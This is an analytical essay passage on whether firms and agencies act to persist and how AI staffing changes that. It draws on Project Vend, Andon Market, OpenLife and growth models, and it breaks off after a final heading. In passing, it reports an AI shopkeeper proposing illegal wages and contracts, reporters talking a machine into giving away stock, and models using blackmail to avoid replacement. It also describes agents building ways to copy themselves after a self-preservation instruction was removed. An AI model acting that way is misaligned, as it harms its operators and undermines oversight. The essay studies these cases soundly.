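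| Company B | 2 become 1 | 8 stay at 8 | 20% falls to 11% |
| Both together | 10 become 13 | 10 become 12 | 50% rises to 52% |

Lending becomes less common inside each company but more common overall, because the company with more lending grows much faster. If π is 1 for a depot that lends and 0 for one that hoards, selection between companies contributes 0.105 and selection within them contributes −0.08. The total, 0.025, equals the average fitness of 1.25 multiplied by the 0.02 rise in the share of depots that lend. If the companies had differed less in growth, hoarding would have become more common overall, much as the quality office can grow at its company's expense.

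For firms that use AI, Harré splits the second term into selection among people, selection among AI systems, and cross terms. A cross term would be positive if, for example, people gained influence in a firm when the AI systems they worked with performed well. The cross terms are covariances, which are calculated from paired values, so measuring them requires deciding which person to pair with which system.

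Harré then models how rules spread among firms. The share r of firms that use a rule changes at the rate r(V − V̄), where V is the rule's fitness and V̄ is the average fitness of all the rules. He defines V as how well people and AI systems perform under the rule, minus the cost of running it. Survival has no separate term, so a rule that helped a firm last but made it perform worse would not spread in this model, although that is the kind of rule that matters most here.

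One of his examples is a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers consecutive shifts with less than eight hours between them. He reports that absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system, which he counts as selection against it. But Amazon itself survived, so the case looks more like managers correcting a mistake than like some firms surviving while others fail. The Price equation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it describes which quantities varied together, whatever the cause.

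### How often companies and agencies die

Selection among organisations requires some of them to die, and many do. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company counted as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies died within about ten years, and a company's risk of dying in a given year hardly depended on its age.

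The estimated half-life depends on the method. It is about 7 years if one counts only companies that were born and died within the period, which leaves out the long-lived ones. Methods that include companies still alive at the end give estimates between 10 and 12 years.

If some companies had routines that made them much safer than others, the average risk of death should fall with age. Suppose half of all companies had a 15% chance of dying each year and half had a 5% chance. The average risk would start at 10%. After twenty years, about nine in ten survivors would belong to the safer half, and the average risk would fall to 6%. Daepp and colleagues found no such steady fall, and companies were less likely to die in their first few years on the market than later.

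This is evidence against strong and lasting differences in companies' ability to survive, but it isn't decisive. Companies that reach the stock market have already outlasted many others, so much of the selection may have happened earlier. The benefit of experience could also be cancelled out as the market moves away from what an old company does well. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer.

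The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the once-common belief that government agencies hardly ever die in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Lewis reports that Kaufman's data covered 421 agencies, of which only 27 had ended. Since the sample included closed agencies only if they had existed in 1923, the closure rate should be calculated from the 1923 agencies alone, about 15% of which had gone by 1973. The sample also left out agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were.

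Lewis listed 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies and some others. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. His paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Some of these agencies did not disappear completely. Lewis counts an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created a Surface Transportation Board to do what remained of its job. The government seldom gives up a function altogether, so an agency's work may continue after the agency is gone.

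Politics had a lot to do with which agencies ended. An agency's risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at its creation, and roughly twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those that the executive set up. *Political Learning from Rare Events* used data on US agencies from the same years and found that the risk did not simply fall as agencies got older.

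Agencies therefore vary and die at different rates, but it is less clear that selection favours particular routines. A statutory basis is something an agency is given when it is created, not a way of working. Lewis gives one suggestive case, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome predictions about cotton prices and angered southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it and gave its functions to two other agencies. Agencies that avoid unwelcome forecasts may last longer, whether or not their staff are trying to please Congress. Lewis's statistics don't measure such habits, though. Agencies also don't produce offspring that inherit them, so whether the habits persist depends on officials staying on or copying one another.

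### What the death rate shows about firms

Firms can be organised to persist even though half of the listed ones disappear within about ten years. Most fish die soon after hatching, yet their bodies still work to keep them alive. Whether an activity preserves a firm depends on how long the firm would last without it. A parcel company that cannot collect payments soon closes, so even a ten-year life takes a great deal of upkeep.

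The causes of company deaths are stronger evidence against the claim than the death rate. In the data that Daepp and colleagues used, mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15.2% of the companies had only left the stock market. Most of these companies had not run out of money. Shareholders often agree to a takeover because the buyer offers a good price, and they can do so even when the company is working well. If survival were the overriding end of most firms, it would be hard to explain why so many disappear through takeovers.

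An acquired company may continue inside its new owner. Beer dismissed buyers' promises to preserve a subsidiary's independence as "poppycock", because links to the parent company inevitably take away some of the subsidiary's freedom to act. Whether the company has survived then depends on whether survival means keeping its staff and products or keeping its ability to make its own decisions.

So the evidence fits firms that work hard to survive the next few months but whose owners will often end them for the right price. It gives little support to the idea that firms in general pursue their own survival over decades and put it above everything else.

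### When a group decides to close

An organisation can also have goals because its members have agreed on them. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent with its own beliefs and goals, which it forms through procedures for combining its members' judgements. These goals need not match what most members want.

Suppose the three trustees of a charity for a single disease agree that it should close if the disease is beaten and the charity has no other useful work to do.

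| | Is the disease beaten? | Is there no other useful work? | Should the charity close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but each of the two reasons for closing has majority support, while closing itself does not. If the trustees vote on the reasons and accept whatever follows, the charity adopts the goal of closing, although two of the three trustees think it should stay open. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to be consistent cannot follow the majority on every question.

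An organisation can adopt a goal through a formal procedure even if the goal doesn't help it survive. A persistence-driven end comes from whatever keeps the organisation going, and nobody has to vote for it. The two coincide when a board adopts a plan to save a failing company, but they conflict in a charity that has voted to close on a set date. After the vote, the fundraisers keep signing up donors for three-year pledges to meet their targets. The finance director sees the reserves falling and launches an appeal. The grants office invites applications for projects that will run past the closing date. When that date arrives, the charity still has promises to keep and money to spend, so the trustees postpone closure for three years.

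On List and Pettit's account, the charity's goal was still to close, at least if it usually carries out its trustees' decisions. But an agent is supposed to act on its goals. If the trustees vote every three years to close and the charity never does, it becomes hard to call closing its goal in anything but name.

Formal decisions do sometimes prevail. In Lewis's data, agencies that the government designed to be temporary were about 3.7 times as likely to end in a given year as otherwise similar agencies. One was the Resolution Trust Corporation, which had a specific job to do in a limited time. It probably helps that people who join such an agency know from the start that they will need another job.

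## What changes when AI systems do an institution's work

Suppose the owner of the parcel company replaces her staff with AI systems over several years. The company still earns its income from deliveries and still needs vans, contracts and a place on the state register. But each replacement swaps one kind of dependence on people for a dependence on something else.

### Replacing the parcel company's staff

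The owner first replaces the drivers with vans that drive themselves and carry a small robot to take each parcel to the door. The company no longer needs people who can read an address and stay polite to strangers, so it relies less on the households and schools that produce them. It relies more on the electricity supply, the mobile network, and the van maker, which updates the driving software and could switch it off. Experienced drivers used to teach new ones, so the company produced some of its own driving skill, but now it buys all of it.

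Next, a program built on a language model replaces the dispatcher and plans the routes. The company used to depend on her turning up every morning and on things she knew but never wrote down, such as which shop locks its back gate on Mondays. It now depends on the model's provider and on its own records of the routes. The company could maintain this part of the work better than before, because it can keep its records when it changes provider, whereas the dispatcher took her knowledge with her.

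Then AI agents replace the bookkeeper and the sales manager. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan and to take actions such as sending emails or paying bills. Later they also make most of the owner's daily decisions. The company no longer needs a person to judge when to borrow or which customers to keep. It depends even more on the model provider, and it still needs someone with the legal standing to sign for a loan.

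The bank makes the company hire an outside accountant to check its books every year, and trusts her partly because she would lose her licence if she knowingly approved false ones. When an AI system does the checking, the bank has to trust whoever supplies the system. It also has to make sure that the auditing system doesn't share the bookkeeping system's faults, because two copies of one model are more likely than two accountants to miss the same errors.

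The earlier test for a self-sustaining set also applies to the new company. Staff training, one of the original eight processes, disappears, and the surroundings now supply skill. The other seven processes still form a self-sustaining set, but the company makes less of what it needs. If the supply of skill stops, the algorithm deletes five of the seven processes on the first pass and the other two on the second. A company with human staff seldom loses its skills all at once. When one driver in twelve resigns, the others can cover her round for a while, but if a single model does the driving, dispatching and bookkeeping, all three can stop on the same day.

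Buying in AI therefore doesn't make the firm self-sufficient. The provider runs its model in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and advanced chips from a small number of makers. All these companies employ people, so the parcel company still depends on households. It used to pay eighteen households in and around its town directly, and now it pays many thousands elsewhere through a chain of suppliers. Running a free model on its own computer would protect it from a provider that raised its prices or closed its account, but it would still have to buy the chips and the electricity. Whether the whole chain could run with few people is a question about the economy rather than one firm.

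### Refusing, reporting and leaving

Suppose the parcel company is short of cash and puts off fixing the brakes on a van. A human driver may refuse to take it out, report the company to the vehicle inspectors, or leave for a rival. Each of these hurts the company, so the owner has a reason to fix the brakes even if she cares only about keeping the business open.

AI systems can also refuse some requests. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* trial, a version of its language model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But a model's refusals depend largely on how its provider trained it, so they will be much the same in every company that uses it. If the parcel company has twelve human drivers, only one has to object to an instruction, whereas twelve copies of a model will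 probably all object or all comply.

An AI system also can't leave the way a driver can. If one copy stops working, the company can start another, and a rival can rent the same model whether or not the company keeps using it.

Australia's welfare system shows what can happen when an agency no longer needs its officers' agreement. From 2015 to 2019 the government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's record of their income for the whole year, and often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no job and claimed benefits in the second, averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she wasn't working. The software would then calculate that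 she owed money.

This was ordinary rule-following software, not AI, but it took over a decision that officers used to make. Officers had looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often by asking employers for pay records. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left people to find their old payslips. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

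Some staff warned their superiors that the debts were wrong, but the letters kept going out until people challenged the scheme in court. Under the old system, an officer who distrusted a calculation could hold up the debt while she checked it. After automation, she could still complain, but the scheme could issue debts without her. The agency's survival didn't depend on accurate debts either, because parliament funded it and the scheme was expected to save money.

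### Jaeger's argument about algorithms

A parcel company run by AI, with no staff, would still do things that keep it in business. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that such a company could have a purpose of its own. It starts from the organisational account of living things, in which an organism makes its own parts and its primary goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective, data and hardware from outside, so Jaeger argues that it always acts on behalf of somebody else.

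An algorithm also does nothing to keep itself in existence. People can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself and falls apart if it stops.

Jaeger accepts that a program could simulate a cell producing itself, but the simulated cell would run on a computer it had not built. In a real cell, the genes carry the code for the enzymes that read and copy the genes, so what one might call the cell's software and hardware make each other. Putting the program in a robot would not change this, because engineers would still have to supply the sensors and motors. Jaeger thinks an algorithm could overcome the limitation only by generating its own hardware according to its own goals, which he doesn't expect any time soon.

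He also claims that algorithms can handle only well-defined problems, and he concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the current approach. This part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2023, because AI agents have since opened shops from a one-line instruction, though the shops weren't profitable. But the argument about self-manufacture doesn't depend on what AI can do, since a program could run a shop very well without having purposes of its own.

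This doesn't seem to rule out purposes in a larger system that has AI among its parts, because the parts of a self-maintaining system need not make themselves. No enzyme makes itself, and the point of closure is that other parts make it. Jaeger himself says that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not in what it is made of. So a routing program's lack of purposes doesn't show that the company using it has none, just as a company's purposes wouldn't disappear if its dispatcher stopped caring about the business.

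The organisational account creates a different difficulty for the parcel company. Mossio and colleagues hold that a part has a function only if the system helps to produce and maintain it. A pacemaker keeps its owner alive, but her body neither makes nor repairs it, so by this rule it is useful but has no function. The company's AI model is in much the same position, because the provider makes and runs it and the company pays only a tiny share of the cost. A company that replaces its staff with bought-in AI therefore has fewer parts with functions than before, and a weaker claim to a purpose of its own.

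A system that also included the makers of models, chips and electricity would have a better claim, since it would produce the AI it relied on. Jaeger could reply that any purposes in it would come from the people who work there, and that would be hard to refute while people do so much of the work. But the fact that people designed the system for their own ends wouldn't show that it had no purpose of its own, since farmers breed cows for milk and a cow still has a purpose of her own.

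### Shops with AI managers

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can run a business. Many of the best-documented trials involve Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI systems. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in February 2025. In it, a language model starts with $500 and a vending machine, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it can't pay for ten days in a row.

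The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended below $500. In one run it wrongly believed its stock had arrived, failed to fill the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close a business and went on charging the fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a crime. The business could have carried on, so the model was clearly not acting to keep it going in that run.

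*Project Vend* moved the test into the real world in spring 2025. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it named Claudius, run a shop for about a month with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Under its instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

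The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could identify the threat to the business and a remedy, but it didn't stick to the remedy.

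Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Newer models and better tools helped, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People at Anthropic and Andon Labs had noticed the problem and written the rule, which means much of the shop's regulation came from outside it.

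The second phase still needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved purchases. They also stepped in when Claudius was about to break the law. It proposed to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and was ready to sign a type of onion contract that a 1958 statute forbids. Neither Claudius nor its AI manager identified the problem with the contract until a staff member told them about the law. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded one of the machines to give away its entire stock.

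*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went on to open shops and cafés within about a year. The best known is Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it lacks a tool or faces a strategic choice.

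About five months after the opening, a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000 from customers, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. So sales covered only about a third of the rent and AI costs, not counting stock or wages.

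Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months, so Luna's handling of staff is better evidence that survival doesn't guide its decisions. It approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and it answered with some version of "no worries".

Luna eventually recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Stan reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop, and etailment reports that the company had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

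Employees in the shop fill other gaps. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who says it is almost as if he runs the store and the AI has a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Another employee told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things.

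Outsiders, rather than Luna itself, maintain and replace the AI manager. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson said that the founders would switch to better models as companies released them, and that he thought a future model could make the shop profitable. He may be right, given how much the vending business improved between its two phases.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with a manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. In September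 Andon Labs announced that it would let other people run organisations on its platform, at first through a waiting list, so there may soon be trials that it doesn't pay for.

### Agents that had to pay their own way

The shopkeeping agents had instructions to make a profit. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested survival more directly. They put six language-model agents on the internet for about twelve weeks with memory, online accounts and a budget, but no assigned task. Every use of the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would stop running, which the researchers treated as its death.

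The starting balance was $600, and none of the agents earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays by one of the agents. This was the first income that any of them had earned outside a task from the researchers.

The agents did adapt somewhat. When mass posting brought little response, they began writing more distinctively and building relationships. After one of them ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email, they began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also set up a system for vouching for one another's identity and a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent if its host computer failed.

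This looks a little like parts maintaining one another, but it didn't pay for any computing. Agents can coordinate without being able to sustain themselves.

People did much of the upkeep in OpenLife by creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues had also deleted a standard instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation, and described the agents as "artificial life" in their prompts. Self-started activity rose steeply afterwards, and the researchers accept that they cannot separate what emerged from what their rewording caused. Persisting was therefore at least partly an assigned purpose. The researchers do not claim closure or autopoiesis for their agents.

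They blame the failure to earn a living partly on the internet, where phone checks and other sign-up barriers assume a human user. But they also found that a model that is good at solving a problem it is given is markedly worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to persist. So AI systems might keep the parcel company's books and plan its routes without a mistake, and still fail to notice that half its customers are about to go out of business.

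### How AI changes the pressure to survive

Spending limits seem the most likely to become stronger of the four mechanisms that can make an organisation act to survive. The parcel company's bookkeeper checked the forecast on Fridays, and the owner had only a few ways to respond. An AI system could check it every hour and try dozens of responses, such as renegotiating each supply contract separately. By Ashby's law, having more responses would let it keep the company steady through more kinds of trouble. But Claudius had an explicit warning about bankruptcy and sold at a loss anyway. Until AI systems reliably act on such warnings, a worried owner is probably better at keeping a company in business.

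Staff who need their jobs have less influence when AI systems do the work. An AI system has no wages or pension to lose if a company closes. Masumori and colleagues cite experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid replacement, but a model that acts to preserve itself won't necessarily act to preserve the company it works for, just as government scientists could keep their jobs without saving their agency. The company's suppliers are more likely to have a stake in its survival. At Andon Market, for example, the landlord and the model provider have benefited more from the shop than its owners have.

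AI could make support units more or less likely to grow for their own sake. Checking agents are easy to add, so an owner might not notice that she has fifty of them reporting on one another. The AI manager in *Project Vend* was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". This wasted computing time, but neither agent gained a bigger budget from it, so it was not quite the self-serving growth that Beer described. On the other hand, a support unit is easier to remove when nobody loses a job.

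Selection could become faster because software copies routines exactly. The speculative essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes an agent with $50 that does a $40 programming job for $30 in computing costs. Its creator has told it to copy itself, with everything it has learned, once it has more than $150. Agents that lose money stop running and those that make money multiply, so profitable habits, including fraud, spread.

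The essay offers this as a parable, and it depends on agents that cover their costs, which neither Luna nor the OpenLife agents do. They have hardly faced selection, because the people running the trials pay for the losses. Selection also needs variation, and firms that rent the same few models may behave more alike. They might then fail together in a crisis, and selection would have less effect because the survivors would differ less from the rest.

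### A market where programs do most of the trading

Stock markets have used automated decision-makers for much longer than shops have. By 2010, estimates typically attributed at least half of US share trading to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. People own these firms and set the programs' limits, but they do not approve each trade.

On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of large US companies. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, the program sold faster when more contracts were changing hands, and ignored the price. High-frequency programs bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and so sped up the selling. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.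 As prices plunged, many other firms' programs stopped trading because the moves had gone beyond their safety limits, and some shares sold for a cent.

Prices are a constraint that traders maintain by trading, and for a few minutes they failed to maintain it. Each program that stopped was protecting its owner from losses, much as the parcel company's alarm protects it from running out of cash. Together, though, the programs left the market without usable prices. The market as a whole was therefore not acting to preserve itself, even though the firms may have been.

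The recovery depended on rules that people had written. The exchange's system halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and buyers began to come back. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices.

The regulators could also trace the selling program to one fund. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, argues that most regulation assumes somebody can identify the responsible decision-makers and make them comply. He expects AI-run organisations with anonymous owners to break this assumption. His main example is trading, although he wrote that organisations capable of such complex operations did not yet exist.

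### AI that helps to make its successor

The parcel company now gets its skills from a model provider, so it matters how far the provider can maintain itself. Models go out of date and need replacing, as vans do. AI developers already use their current models to help with research on the next ones.

Claude's work is part of a loop. Customers pay for it, the money helps to fund computers and researchers, and these produce the next version of Claude with some help from the current one. Anthropic persists through this loop as each model is replaced. The company still gets its chips, its electricity and much of its capital from outside.

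Suppose a developer announced that its model led a quarter of its research, up from almost none six months earlier. If the developer had designed the measure and used its own models to rate the work, an outside evaluator might use a different threshold for leading a project rather than helping with it, and get a different figure. The rise would probably be more informative than the level if the ratings were consistent.

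Even an accurate figure would not mean that a quarter of the research could continue without people. Losing a single supply was enough to stop the whole parcel company. Similarly, if people still have to choose the research priorities and check the results, the loop would stop without them, no matter how much of the other work the model leads.

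## Economies that could run and grow without people

The parcel company can replace its staff with AI, but it still delivers to people. In his blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines companies that don't need people even as customers. One company turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and mining robots, even if no person wanted either.

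Alexander doubts that this would happen. The first companies could sell only to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every company's sales should still lead back to something that a person wants. Nobody wants a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other, so nobody would pay to set one up, and it could form only by accident. His example is a pair of bidding programs that drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million without producing any more books.

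He is less sure about long chains of companies in which each serves the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies wasted 1% of its effort, and the losses compounded, only about 37% of the effort at the far end would still serve the person at the start.

The steel loop could keep going only if each robot produced at least as much steel before wearing out as it took to build. If a robot takes two tonnes of steel to build and produces only one, the two companies will run down the steel they started with. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do this calculation for any number of goods in a paper published in English in 1945.

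### Von Neumann's growth model

Take an economy with only two goods, machines and energy, which it uses up to make more of both.

| To make one unit of | Machines used up | Energy used up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Energy | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose the economy has 100 machines and 100 units of energy and puts all of them into production. It can use 71 machines and 57 units of energy to make about 143 machines, and the other 29 machines and 43 units of energy to make about 143 units of energy. Both stocks have grown by 43%, and the economy can do the same again next period.

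To find this rate directly, let m be the number of machines the economy makes and e the amount of energy. We want a mix of goods that uses up the same fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of each:

0.5m + 0.2e = λm

0.4m + 0.3e = λe

These equations have a solution other than zero only if (0.5 − λ)(0.3 − λ) = 0.2 × 0.4, which simplifies to λ² − 0.8λ + 0.07 = 0. The possible values of λ, called eigenvalues, are 0.7 and 0.1. A value of 0.1 would require a negative amount of one of the goods, so λ must be 0.7, which requires equal amounts of machines and energy. Production in these proportions uses up 70% of the quantity it makes, so if the economy reinvests everything, it grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

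Suppose people consume a share c of the economy's output. The growth factor becomes (1 − c)/0.7. If they consume a fifth, growth falls from 43% to 14%. At c = 0.3 the economy only replaces itself, and above that it shrinks. People's consumption can only lower growth in this economy, because they do no work.

Unlike the test for autocatalytic sets, this calculation takes quantities into account.

### How much growth people's work allows

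Suppose each unit of output, whether machines or energy, also needs one worker. The economy starts with 300 workers, and their number grows by 1% a period. Making 100 units of each good takes 200 workers, and making 143 of each in the next period takes 286, so there are enough workers for both. Making 204 of each in the period after that would take 408 workers, but there are only 306. Output reaches only about 153 of each, and from then on it grows by 1% a period, like the workforce.

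Growth of 1% takes only 70.7% of output. Once labour is scarce, the remaining 29.3% can't make the economy grow any faster, so people can consume up to that much without slowing growth.

Better methods raise the limit. If the work needed for each unit fell by 2% a period, the same economy could grow by about 3%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes rich countries as having grown in roughly this way since the Industrial Revolution. They have accumulated capital, but they have also needed technology that raises what each worker can do, and that technology has improved by about 2% a year.

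Replacing the workers with machines removes the limit but slows growth at first. If replacing the worker behind each unit of output takes an extra 0.05 machines and 0.05 units of energy, λ rises to 0.8 and growth falls from 43% to 25%. The economy can keep growing at 25% for as long as it has materials and room, whereas the economy with workers slowed to 1% after two periods. If the replacement took more than 0.15 of each good per unit of output, the economy would shrink without people.

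Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case of full replacement as:

Y = AK + BL

In a simple model, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces in a year. As machines accumulate, labour's share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero, even if wages don't fall. Suppose workers produce 100 every year, while machines produce 50 in the first year and double their output every year. Ten years later, machines produce 51,200, and labour's share has fallen from two thirds to 0.2%.

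In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gets a similar result from a model in which computing power can do all valuable work. The economy automates every task that would otherwise hold up growth. People may keep some of the other tasks, but labour's share of income tends to zero.

Under full automation, land and minerals could replace labour as the limit on growth. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, long-run growth is about 1.5 times the rate at which technology improves if machines receive 33% of income, their figure for before full automation. If machines instead receive 95% and natural resources the other 5%, growth is 20 times that rate. So if technology improves by 1% a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year.

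However, fast growth would not show that an economy could run without people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that rapid automation could cause a short surge in growth even if some tasks still needed human input. The two-good economy also grew by 43% in the period before it ran out of workers.

### An estimate from 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* belongs to a series of LessWrong forum posts that calculates von Neumann's growth rate for the United States. The series combines official tables of what 398 industries buy from one another with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It then adds two more industries, one that makes robots and one that sells computing.

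The calculation assumes that machines can do all the work but no other technology improves. In it, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, since it can work nearly round the clock. An AI server costs about $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. These figures are guesses. Humanoid robots now cost several times as much, and the estimate of how much computing matches a human brain could be a hundred times too high or too low.

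A revision in May 2026 lowered the results somewhat. The revised estimate is that the economy would double in nine to fourteen months if it reinvested all its output. The faster figure assumes that factories never stop, and the slower one that they run as they would in a national emergency. Both allow for construction delays and for mining that needs twice as much equipment as today. If people also consumed a plausible share of output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

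Some of what the tables count as necessary for production is really there for the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives the example of a mining company that buys lunch for its miners, builds offices for its managers and uses vehicles with cabs for drivers. Without people, the company could spend that money on digging.

These growth rates apply only once an economy has the right mix of industries, and the US has too many restaurants and too few steelworks. Part 2 therefore imagines a separate autonomous sector, which starts with investment from the existing economy and reinvests everything it makes. If the sector's capital K grows at the rate g, and the rest of the economy adds an amount i each year, then:

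K(t) = (i/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose g is 0.6, outside investment is 5% of GDP a year, and the sector needs capital worth two years of GDP to match the old economy's output. It reaches that level in about 5.4 years. Doubling the outside investment saves only about a year, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output.

Critics of the series have asked whether its 398 industry categories are detailed enough. The tables group the most advanced chips with simpler electronics, so they could hide a shortage of the few machines that can print advanced chips. The author replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but he had not looked into the issue in detail. According to the series, there also isn't enough oil to build an economy five times the size of today's. Such an economy would have to run mostly on electricity, and it would grow more slowly if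 it relied on solar power and batteries.

The figures are also maximum rates, not forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced robots might one day multiply as quickly as fruit flies, but points out that robots, unlike fruit flies, could be slowed by requirements such as planning permission. People might also do much of the early work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, before fully autonomous factories take over.

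### Who pays for the machines

Machines need outside financing until they can pay for themselves. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers, through their savings, help fund the automation that replaces them. If automation cuts wages too early, it may run out of funding. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine and AI income are enough to maintain the system and continue automating.

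Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and save 10%, and the owners of machines and AI get 40 and save 30%. The owners save 12, so if continued automation costs 15, the other 3 must come from workers' savings. Later, total income has fallen to 98, but the owners now get 60 of it and save 18, which covers automation's new cost of 17. The economy has reached breakaway although it has become slightly poorer. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen, because a shift of income towards people who save more can outweigh a fall in output. They also find that investors who foresee shrinking wages may do best to reduce their reliance on workers' savings early, while those savings are still useful.

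Breakaway means that automation can continue without the workers' money, as long as the owners keep investing. Automation still depends on the owners, who could decide to spend their income on luxuries instead. Edhan and Hellman distinguish this financial independence from workers from machines' technical ability to build more machines.

### Who buys what the machines make

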